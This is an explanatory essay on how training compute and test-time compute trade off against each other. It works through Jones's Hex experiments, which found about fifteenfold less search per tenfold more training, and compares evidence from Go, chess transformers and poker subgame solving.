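# Exchange rates between training compute and test-time compute

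## What is being exchanged, and how is the rate defined?

A developer that wants better answers from an AI system can train a new model with more computation, or let its existing model work longer on each problem. Both options use arithmetic on computer chips, and both usually raise performance. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce a model. Test-time compute, often called inference compute, is the arithmetic used to run the finished model on one problem. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), compares this to an employer's choice between giving staff more years of training and giving them more time for each task.

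Training compute and test-time compute can substitute for each other within limits, and the exchange rate measures how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found a steady rate for programs that play the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about fifteen. Whether language models have a similarly steady rate matters to developers dividing a compute budget, to forecasters of AI capability, and to regulators, since laws such as the EU AI Act single out models by their training compute.

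### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

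Training takes three times as much compute per token as the forward pass alone, because it adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass because it needs gradients with respect to both the parameters and the inputs. The forward pass takes 2N FLOP and the backward pass 4N, so training takes 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for a run over D tokens. This approximation appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

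A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 trillion training tokens under the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Training on that many tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating one token takes 140 billion FLOP, so a thousand-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The compute used for training could instead generate about 4.2 billion such answers.

These formulas omit most of the arithmetic for attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. This omission matters more now than it did in 2020, because the arithmetic grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, attention takes as much arithmetic in training as everything else when the text length in tokens reaches eight times the width of the model's internal vectors, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. A short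 chat reply is far below that length, but a long chain of reasoning can approach it, and then 2N per token is a serious undercount.

The compute formula also fails for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, unless N counts only the active parameters. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) lists gpt-oss-120b at 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, so processing a token takes roughly 10 billion FLOP rather than 234 billion.

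Quantities that run from 10¹⁴ to 10²³ do not fit on an ordinary chart, so researchers plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step, called an order of magnitude or OOM, multiplies the quantity by ten. The step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ is as wide as the step from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, though it adds ten billion times more arithmetic. A straight rising line on such a chart shows the same improvement with each step, but each improvement takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Ord's example is a chart of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. Its most expensive setting was only about three steps to the right of the cheap setting of the earlier o1, but those steps represented a factor of more than 1,000 and brought the cost to about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would do for $3.

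### Ways to spend test-time compute

The simplest method is repeated sampling, which runs the model k times on the same problem and keeps the best result. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this chance over the problems in a test is called pass@k. At p = 5%, ten attempts use ten times the compute of one and raise the chance from 5% to 40%. Repeated sampling also needs a verifier, which is anything that picks out the correct attempt. A test suite or a proof checker can do this reliably, but a second model trained to score answers does it less well.

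Compute can also go into a longer chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Each additional token takes another 2N FLOP or more. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, and some have low, medium and high effort settings that change how much they write. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a related method in which a model revises its earlier answers in sequence. They also tried a version of tree search, the third main method, in which a verifier scores partial solutions and the search extends the promising ones.

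Tree search has been used longest in games, mostly as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, divides each iteration into four phases. Selection starts from the current position and follows a rule for choosing moves until it reaches the edge of the stored tree. Expansion adds a new position there, simulation plays the game out from that position at random, and backpropagation uses the result to update the record of every position on the path. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, replaces the random play with a neural network. The network gives a probability for each possible move, which decides what the search tries first, and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the outcome (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). After the last iteration,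 the program plays the move that the search visited most. Changing the number of iterations therefore changes the test-time compute. AlphaZero's developers used 800 iterations per move during training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), but the same network can play with ten or ten thousand.

Games also need their own measure of performance, since a player has no percentage of correct answers, only results against particular opponents. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. In the standard formula, a player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary; Jones set it at perfect play. The system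 also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors, so ratings there give no information about who will win.

### The curve and its slope

Suppose a researcher runs many models, each with many amounts of test-time compute, and plots every combination that scores 70% on some test. The horizontal axis shows training compute and the vertical axis shows test-time compute, both on logarithmic scales. The points form an iso-performance curve, which slopes downwards because a model trained with more compute needs less test-time compute per problem to reach the same score. A score of 80% would give another curve, further up and to the right.

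The exchange rate is minus the slope of this curve. Writing T for training compute and I for test-time compute per problem,

r = −(change in log I) / (change in log T), at equal performance.

The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude of test-time compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, the research group Epoch AI describes it as what economists would call an elasticity, with the sign flipped. In a separate analysis of increasing returns in AI, Epoch AI writes the same relation as f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c), where T is training compute, I is test-time compute, and the exponent c is the exchange rate. If training compute is divided by x and test-time compute is multiplied by x^c, output stays the same.

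Suppose a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁴ FLOP on each problem, and the exchange rate is 1.2. A second model, trained with only 10²³ FLOP, can match it by using 10^1.2 (about sixteen) times as much compute on each problem, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the curve stays straight for another order of magnitude, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would need about 250 times the first model's compute per problem.

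A tenfold smaller training run normally produces a smaller model, which uses less compute per token. If the developer shrinks parameters and data in equal proportion, the parameter count N falls by a factor of about 3.2, so sixteen times the test-time compute lets the smaller model generate about fifty times as many tokens. Anyone who counted tokens instead of FLOP would report a rate of 1.7 for the same pair of models.

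Authors also state the rate as its reciprocal, the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of test-time compute is worth. At a rate of 1.2, ten times more test-time compute is worth 1/1.2 = 0.83 orders of magnitude of training, or a run about seven times larger. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord puts one order of magnitude of inference at 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining, with 0.7 as a rule of thumb. As reciprocals, the range is 1 to 2 and the rule of thumb is 1.43.

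| Exchange rate | Test-time compute that replaces a tenfold cut in training | Training compute that tenfold test-time compute is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 6.8 times |
| 1.43 | 27 times | 5 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 3.2 times |

When the rate is high, test-time compute is therefore a poor substitute for training compute, because it takes a lot of test-time compute to make up for missing training.

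Factors and orders of magnitude are also easy to confuse. Jones's factor of fifteen is a rate of log₁₀ 15, or 1.18. Ruiloba Portilla reports that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. This estimate is based on two groups of models that reach the same score on a science test, one using 1.6 million tokens and the other 111,300. But the ratio of those token counts is about 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, and token counts don't reflect any difference in compute per token between the groups.

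The curve may not be straight. If it bends, the rate varies along it, and a single number describes only the stretch where it was measured. Ruiloba Portilla describes the curves for current language models as roughly L-shaped. On the vertical part of the L, no amount of test-time compute makes up for a further cut in training. On the horizontal part, extra training no longer saves much test-time compute per problem. Developers can usefully trade one for the other only around the bend, and the range of compute over which they can do so is called the span. Epoch AI puts the typical span at a few orders of magnitude, even when several methods are combined. A developer may gain more from a mediocre rate over a long span than from a favourable rate over a short one.

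### One payment or many

The exchange rate concerns compute per problem, but a developer's total compute also depends on the number of problems, because the developer trains the model once and uses test-time compute on every problem. In the invented case above, the smaller training run saves 9 × 10²³ FLOP but adds about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to each problem, so the saving lasts for roughly 600 million problems. A laboratory that wants answers to a thousand hard questions should therefore choose the smaller run, whereas a company with a popular chatbot could use up the saving quickly.

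The number of uses does not change the rate, because multiplying every I by the same number of problems shifts the whole curve up on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. However, the number of uses does affect which point on the curve requires the least total compute, and therefore the best way to divide a budget.

Snell and colleagues use the phrase "exchange rate between FLOPs" in a different sense. They compare a small model with one that has M times as many parameters and the same training data. The larger model takes M times as much compute to train and to run. If the small model is given the same total compute as the larger one, its inference compute can grow by a factor of M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number in its training data. The 3 is the ratio of training FLOPs per token (6N) to inference FLOPs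 per token (2N) for a model with N parameters.

For M = 14, close to the size ratio in their experiments, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference compute when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and only 16 times when R is 22. This factor is how much an equal budget allows, whereas the exchange rate is how much the small model needs to match the large model's performance. Only an experiment can show whether the budget is enough.

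Heavy test-time compute also ties up hardware. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips that trained a model can run it on only 1% as many tasks at once. The financial cost may be more temporary. Epoch AI notes in a reply to Ord that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so a use that is too expensive when a model is released may be affordable later.

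## What did the Hex experiments measure?

The exchange rate for Hex was a by-product of a larger study, in which Jones tested whether experiments on a small version of a problem could predict the results of experiments on a larger version that needs more compute. During the study, Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, suggested also comparing training compute with test-time compute. The comparison takes up a few sentences and two charts. It reuses the models, ratings and compute counts of the main study, so its reliability depends on how Jones produced them.

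### A game with a known best result

Hex is a game for two players on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws. People usually play on an 11 × 11 board, but a 3 × 3 board has the same rules and is far easier. Jones could therefore vary the difficulty by changing only the board size. The simple rules also make the game fast to run on a graphics processor (GPU). Chess and Go have minor rules, such as castling, that make programs more complicated and easier to get wrong.

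Small boards also provide an absolute standard of play. MoHex, an existing Hex program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and Jones set its rating there at zero. Under the standard Elo formula, a program rated −500 should win about 5% of its games against a perfect opponent.

The first player can always win at Hex with perfect play, so people normally let the second player swap sides after the first move. Jones left this rule out and had each program play black, which moves first, as often as white. Two perfect players would then each win every game as black and lose every game as white, scoring 50%. The strongest trained programs scored close to 50% in 128 games against MoHex, and Jones concluded that they were on par with perfect play.

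A sample of 128 games cannot rule out a small gap. For example, a program that would score 45% against MoHex in the long run is about 35 Elo points below perfect play. That error is small compared with the gap between random and perfect play on the largest board, which is almost 1,900 points.

### How AlphaZero learns

Jones trained every program with AlphaZero, which starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. Its developers set out the training loop in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network's move probabilities p and its value estimate v guide the tree search, which returns its own move probabilities π, based on how often it visited each move. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually a better guide than p. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends with a result z, which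 is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term grows when the value estimate is far from the actual result. The second grows when the network gives a low probability to moves the search preferred. The third penalizes large weights θ, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The network gradually learns to predict what the search found without looking ahead itself, which makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

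During training, Jones used a 64-node search for each self-play move. Producing one training position therefore takes about 64 evaluations of the network, while learning from it once takes about as much compute as three evaluations. By this estimate, about 95% of the training compute is search. The training side of the Hex exchange rate is therefore mostly search, like the test-time side, but its results are stored in the network's weights.

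### The models and the matches

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying the training compute by changing the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and the length of the run. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. Most other settings, including the 64-node search, stayed the same.

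Each run also produced saved copies, called snapshots, at intervals that grew exponentially with compute. A run that reached its compute limit produced 21 snapshots, and the study's 200 runs produced 2,800 in total. Each snapshot counts as a separate program with its own amount of training compute, so each one is a separate data point.

Jones then had the snapshots play each other in 1,024 matches per pair, with each snapshot playing each colour in half of them. The results of these matches, about 700 million in total, determined the Elo ratings.

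All the training took about 500 GPU-hours on consumer RTX 2080 Ti cards, and the matches took about 100 more. One card could train a program to nearly perfect play on the 9 × 9 board in a little under three hours. By comparison, DeepMind had used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's self-play games. Hex took so little compute that Jones could train enough models to trace whole curves, which would have been very expensive in chess or Go at the time.

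### Strength against training compute

Within a single training run, a program's Elo stays near the level of random play at first, then rises, then levels off. Jones took the best rating that any snapshot achieved at each level of training compute, which gives a frontier for each board. Each frontier has a flat section at random play, a straight incline when compute is on a logarithmic axis, and another flat section at perfect play. One formula describes the inclines on all seven boards:

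Elo = 510 log₁₀ T − 430b − 4,400,

where T is training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board in cells. Each tenfold increase in training compute thus adds about 500 Elo. When the board grows by one cell in each direction, log₁₀ T must rise by 430/510, or 0.84, to keep the rating the same. Perfect play therefore takes about seven times as much training compute with each step in board size.

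| Board | Largest network (layers × neurons) | Compute limit per run (FLOP) | Compute for perfect play, from the fit (FLOP) | Elo of random play, from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4 × 2 | 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | −240 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 × 16 | 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹² | −510 |
| 5 × 5 | 8 × 16 | 3 × 10¹³ | 7.0 × 10¹² | −780 |
| 6 × 6 | 8 × 128 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹³ | −1,050 |
| 7 × 7 | 8 × 512 | 10¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | −1,320 |
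| 8 × 8 | 8 × 512 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | −1,590 |
| 9 × 9 | 8 × 1,024 | 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | −1,860 |

The main study tested whether a fit to the frontiers from smaller boards could predict the frontiers on larger ones. The fit predicted them well, and its error fell roughly exponentially as Jones added boards to it.

On the incline, a program with twice its opponent's training compute leads by about 150 Elo and should win about 70% of the time. Jones rounds this to two games in three. The player with twice the compute also wins two games in three in a toy game where each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number wins.

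Some of Jones's other summary figures do not match the fitted parameters. Jones writes that each step in board size adds 500 Elo points to the gap between random and perfect play and quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play at all. The parameters give 270 points and a factor of about two. The 500-point slope and the factor of seven do follow from the parameters.

### Fifteen for ten

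All of these ratings come from programs that used a 64-node search in their matches, as they had in training. To measure the trade-off, Jones changed only the size of the search and left the trained networks alone. Snapshots for the 9 × 9 board played with trees of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 nodes. Each combination of snapshot and search size has a training compute, a test-time compute and an Elo rating.

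The next step was to choose a rating, such as −500, and find the cheapest combinations that reach it. For each amount of training compute, there is some smallest amount of test-time compute with which any snapshot achieves −500. Joining these points gives an iso-Elo line, which is the iso-performance curve for a game. The snapshot usually changes along the line, since no single network has more than one amount of training behind it. Jones drew six lines, from −1,500 to −250 in steps of 250, and the chart gives one equation for all of them:

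log₁₀ I = −1.2 log₁₀ T + 0.004 Elo + 29,

where I is test-time compute. For a rating of −500, a program with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training needs about 10⁹ FLOP of test-time compute according to this equation. With ten times as much training it needs only 6 × 10⁷. In words, Jones gives the result as about fifteen times less test-time compute for each tenfold increase in training compute, an exchange rate of about 1.18.

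The second decimal place means little, because a slope that rounds to 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25, which corresponds to factors between 14 and 18. Jones gives no margin of error. Jones is one of the two sources that Forethought cites for its estimate that one order of magnitude of test-time compute is worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

The introduction suggests a different rate. Jones writes there that an extra order of magnitude of training compute reduces test-time compute "by a similar factor", which suggests a rate of 1. The difference is minor for one order of magnitude of training compute but grows with each additional one. Over two orders of magnitude, a rate of 1 cuts test-time compute by a factor of 100, whereas a factor of 15 per order of magnitude cuts it by a factor of 225.

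The equation also gives the separate effect of each kind of compute. With training compute fixed, ten times more test-time compute adds 1/0.004 = 250 Elo. With test-time compute fixed, ten times more training compute adds 1.2/0.004 = 300 Elo. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two, 300/250 = 1.2, so replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.2 orders of magnitude of test-time compute.

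This 300 is lower than the 500 Elo per tenfold of training compute on the frontier, probably because test-time compute also grows along the frontier. The search is fixed at 64 nodes, but more training compute usually goes into a larger network, which uses more arithmetic at every node. If test-time compute grows by about 0.8 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of training compute, it contributes the missing 200 Elo. The coefficients are too heavily rounded for an exact check, and the frontier's slope comes from all seven boards. Still, using the 500 figure as the value of training alone would count some test-time compute as training.

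The same point applies to node counts. Ignoring the input and output layers, a network with two layers of 128 neurons has about 33,000 weights, and one with eight layers of 1,024 has about 8.4 million. The larger network needs about 256 times as much arithmetic per node, so it can search only two nodes with the compute the smaller one uses to search 512. Nodes and compute are interchangeable measures for a single snapshot, because one is a constant multiple of the other, but not across networks of different sizes. The factor of fifteen is for compute.

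### Where the lines bend

The lines the equation describes can be straight only over a limited range. Each snapshot's rating follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of its test-time compute. The rating rises little over the first few nodes, then steeply, and beyond some point it again rises little as nodes are added.

To keep a rating of −500 with less and less training, a developer must give the weaker networks larger searches. Eventually these searches reach the flat upper part of the sigmoid, where even a large increase in nodes makes up for only a little missing training. The iso-Elo line then becomes steeper and finally vertical. The problem is worse at the highest ratings because perfect play is rated zero, and no amount of search can lift a program above that.

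At the other end, a search cannot have fewer than one node. A program with a single-node search plays directly from its network's output, without looking ahead. Once a network is good enough to reach −500 with one node, further training raises its rating but cannot reduce its search. The line then becomes flat, unless the developer moves to a smaller network that uses less compute per evaluation.

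For a given network, searching 512 nodes instead of one takes 2.7 orders of magnitude more test-time compute. At the measured rate, that could replace about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute. The chart covers training compute from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it shows a steady rate over only about two orders of magnitude, much less than the range of training compute in the whole study.

### What could change the rate

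The training results cover seven board sizes, so they are good evidence that the return to training compute, in Elo per order of magnitude, stays the same as the game gets harder. Jones measured the exchange rate between training and test-time compute only on the 9 × 9 board, so the experiments don't show whether it also stays the same. Search might become more valuable on larger boards, where there is more for a network to miss, or less valuable, because 512 nodes cover a smaller share of the possible continuations.

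Some of the regularity also comes from the equation itself, which has a single coefficient for training compute, so the fitted lines for weak and strong play must be parallel. Fitting a separate slope for each rating would show whether the exchange rate is the same at −1,500 and at −250.

The programs were also unusual in using small fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. AlphaZero used convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board. Jones's networks were enough for 9 × 9 Hex, but a network that learns more from each game would make training compute more valuable relative to search. Because every network learned from 64-node searches, the data can't be used to tell whether a program that will play with 512 nodes, or with one, should be trained differently.

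The search was also a modified version of AlphaZero's. Grill, Altché and colleagues showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that AlphaZero's rules for choosing moves approximate the move probabilities that give the highest estimated value without differing too much from the network's own. They proposed computing these probabilities exactly at each step, and Jones adapted their method. The approximation is roughest when the search has made only a few visits, so the exact calculation should help small searches most. Searches of fewer than ten nodes would then perform better than they do in ordinary AlphaZero, and searching longer would add less.

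Jones's implementation of this search also has a bug that affects the constant λ, which sets how closely the search keeps to the network's move probabilities. The bug probably affected the published results, and it is likely why the best exploration setting was 1/16, far from the values other researchers use. An error in λ could change how much each extra node improves play, and so could move the exchange rate in either direction. This seems a better reason for caution about the exact figure than the rounding of 1.2, though the broad pattern of a straight-line trade-off could easily remain after a correction.

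One later paper returned to the test-time data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a general formula for how performance changes with scale. It joins several power laws, each of which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with smooth bends between them. With one bend, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁).

Here y is performance and x is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The constant a is the limit that performance approaches, b sets the overall scale, and c₀ is the slope of the first straight section. The bend is at d₁, the slope changes there by c₁, and f₁ controls how gradual the change is. The formula's inventors acknowledge that with enough bends it can fit any smooth curve, so they tested whether a fit to the smaller values of x would predict performance at the larger ones.

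The Hex test used one of Jones's snapshots, a network with two layers of 128 neurons. The formula accurately predicted the network's Elo at larger search sizes than those used to fit it. This is evidence that the returns to search for a given network are smooth enough to forecast. The test does not provide a second estimate of the exchange rate, because that would require many networks with different amounts of training.

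The refit also points to a possible problem with the units. Caballero and colleagues convert nodes to compute at about 4.12 million FLOP per node, but a network of this size should need only about 0.1 million for one evaluation. If Jones's test-time axis contains the same excess, the iso-Elo lines are all too high by the same factor, but their slope, and therefore the exchange rate, would not change.

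Other games also support the training half of the result. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship between Elo and training compute for AlphaZero programs that play Connect Four and Pentago. The paper adds that if Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, playing strength follows a power law. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. At 500 Elo per order of magnitude, ten times more training compute multiplies those odds by about 18. To find an exchange rate in these games, researchers would also have to vary how long the trained programs search.

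## Do Go, chess and poker show the same rate?

The Hex rate was the ratio of two gains, 300 Elo from tenfold training compute and 250 Elo from tenfold test-time compute, so comparing it with another game requires measuring both gains in that game. An Elo point may mean different things in different games, but the units cancel in the ratio. Studies of other games report many gains from test-time compute but hardly any from training compute alone, so most of them show that search helps but not how much training it replaces.

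### Go: one network with two ratings

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's immediate predecessor to AlphaZero, learned Go entirely from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the final version for 40 days on 29 million games, then entered it in a tournament in two forms. One searched for five seconds per move on a machine with four of Google's TPU chips and reached 5,185 Elo. The other was the raw network, which played the move it rated most probable without searching and reached 3,055. Under the Elo formula, this 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the searching version.

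An earlier version with half as many layers ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so the final version could probably run 10,000 to 20,000 in five seconds. That is about four orders of magnitude more compute than a single evaluation, so the average gain is roughly 500 Elo per order of magnitude.

Both entries used the same trained network, so the difference in their ratings shows the gain from search but not the exchange rate. Calculating the rate would require a second network, trained with a different amount of compute, and the amount of search it needs to reach the same rating. The tournament results are consistent with different rates. The rate would be about 0.6 if ten times as much training compute added 300 Elo in Go, and 1.2 if it added 600.

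Another pair from the same tournament looks more useful, but it can't isolate the effect of training compute. AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version, scored 3,144 Elo with search on 176 GPUs. That is within 90 points of the raw AlphaGo Zero network, which used far less test-time compute. But AlphaGo Fan also learned partly from human games and had an older design. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same training data, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo, and merging the move and value networks added about 600 more. Better methods could therefore account for much of the later program's gain.

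### Chess with the search moved into training

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a strong chess player that does no search when it plays. They took ten million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, to evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This took 8,864 processor-days and produced 15.3 billion estimates of how good a move is. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the transformer scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without considering the opponent's reply.

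Training ran for 10 million steps, each on 4,096 examples of 79 tokens. That is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, not counting the compute Stockfish used. As in Hex, much of the training compute went to search whose results were trained into the weights.

The transformer earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons: people resign lost positions where programs would keep playing, the two pools of players may have different scales, and programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The transformer also uses some search. When it predicts a winning chance above 99% for each of its five best moves, it checks with Stockfish and plays Stockfish's choice, because otherwise it sometimes fails to make progress in won positions.

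The transformer plays without search, but it still needs about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per move when it has about 30 legal moves to score. The version of AlphaZero in the same study has 27.6 million parameters and ran 400 simulations per move. If most of those parameters are convolutional, so that the network applies each one at all 64 squares, 400 simulations take about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, which is close to the transformer's figure. AlphaZero with search still finished 171 points ahead in the study's tournament.

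That tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with and without search:

| Program | Move network alone (Elo) | With 400 simulations (Elo) | Average gain per tenfold test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 270 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 220 |

These gains are close to the 250 Elo in Hex, but they measure the effect of only one kind of compute, and an exchange rate requires both. The transformers don't provide the missing measurement, because going from 9 million to 270 million parameters multiplied both training compute and compute per move by thirty. The rating rose from 2,025 to 2,299, but that 274-point gain reflects both increases.

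Even the largest transformer stayed about 400 points below its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a bigger one would catch up. The return on training also depends on the network's design. The chess-adapted transformer that Daniel Monroe and the Leela team describe in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) plays better than the 270-million-parameter model at a similar size and with less computation. The strongest engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April 2026, though these ratings are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

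### Changing one thing at a time

*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a more recent chess study posted in July on a forum for chess programmers, comes closer to measuring an exchange rate. Alsakka trained a convolutional network with 3.45 million parameters on Stockfish's evaluations of 394 million positions, then varied the search, the training data and the number of parameters separately, and rated each version against Stockfish at several fixed strengths.

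Without search, the network had an Elo rating of 2,448. With 800 simulations it reached 2,734, and each further doubling added about 58 points, up to 2,967 at 12,800 simulations. Over that range, a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds about 190 Elo. Training on eight times as much data added about 90 Elo. The network stayed the same size and saw each position once, so training compute also rose eightfold, which works out to about 100 Elo per tenfold increase. Doubling the parameters had no clear effect.

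Dividing 100 by 190 gives an exchange rate of about 0.5. If that were right, a program with a tenth of the training compute could catch up by searching only three or four times as long, whereas the Hex programs needed fifteen times. But the estimate is very uncertain, because the two ratings behind the 90-point gain have margins of about ±76 and ±107, or ±130 for the difference between them. The rate could therefore be anything from below zero to about 1.3. It also depends on which part of the search curve is used. The first 800 simulations added only about 100 Elo per order of magnitude, and using that figure instead of 190 would give a rate of 1.

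The gain from more training also varies. In an earlier test with a different type of network and no search, the first three doublings of the training data added 80, 93 and 82 Elo, and the last added 29. A small network that has already seen nearly all the available data gains little from more, so search looks like a better substitute for training than it would for a network trained on less data.

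Alsakka also gives an example of how easily this measurement goes wrong. On ratings with a margin of ±89 Elo, a modified search appeared to match the ordinary one while running 4.8 times faster. But in thousands of direct games with matched openings, it was about 200 Elo weaker at the same number of simulations and no stronger with the same thinking time. Measuring an exchange rate requires finding two programs of equal strength. When doubling the search adds 58 Elo, an error of 89 Elo corresponds to a factor of almost three in compute.

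### Poker and the factor of 100,000

Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, has said in talks that 20 seconds of thinking helped a poker program as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. The hosts' notes to Latent Space's interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, give a looser version, in which one unit of test-time compute is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times more model size. Brown's slides for a 2026 lecture at Stanford, *RL for LLMs*, present the comparison under the heading "Scaling in a medium-sized poker game" and cite a 2017 paper as its source.

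No-limit Texas hold'em has far too many situations to solve directly. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a program that first solves a simplified game, in which similar hands are grouped into buckets and treated alike. The solution, called a blueprint, is a large table of what to do in each situation. Partway through a real hand, the program stops using the table and solves the rest of the hand again in finer detail. The blueprint corresponds to a trained model, the number of buckets to the model's size, and the second solution to the search.

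Search is harder in poker than in chess because players can't see each other's cards. The best play at one point depends on which hands the opponent would have reached it with, which in turn depends on what those hands could have won elsewhere in the game. The simplest search method assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. It usually worked well, but in one test it made the program almost ten times easier to beat.

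Brown and Sandholm tested their methods on shortened forms of hold'em that end after the first three shared cards (the flop) or after the fourth (the turn). They measured exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. Exploitability is how much more a perfect opponent could win against a strategy than against perfect play, so lower is better.

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets, no search | 200 buckets, best search |
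|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In the flop games, search made up for a blueprint nearly 150 times smaller. Search did much better in turn hold'em, but the largest blueprint there had only 100 times as many buckets as the smallest. A factor of 100,000 must therefore be an extrapolation, probably from turn hold'em, where a hundredfold increase in buckets roughly halved exploitability. At that rate, reaching an exploitability of 113.3 without search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets as the smallest blueprint.

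A blueprint considerably smaller than the extrapolation suggests would probably be enough to match the search. The extrapolation ends at about 36 million buckets, while turn hold'em has only about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets. A blueprint with a bucket for each situation would solve the full game, with an exploitability close to zero. Exploitability must therefore fall sharply below the straight line before the blueprint reaches that size.

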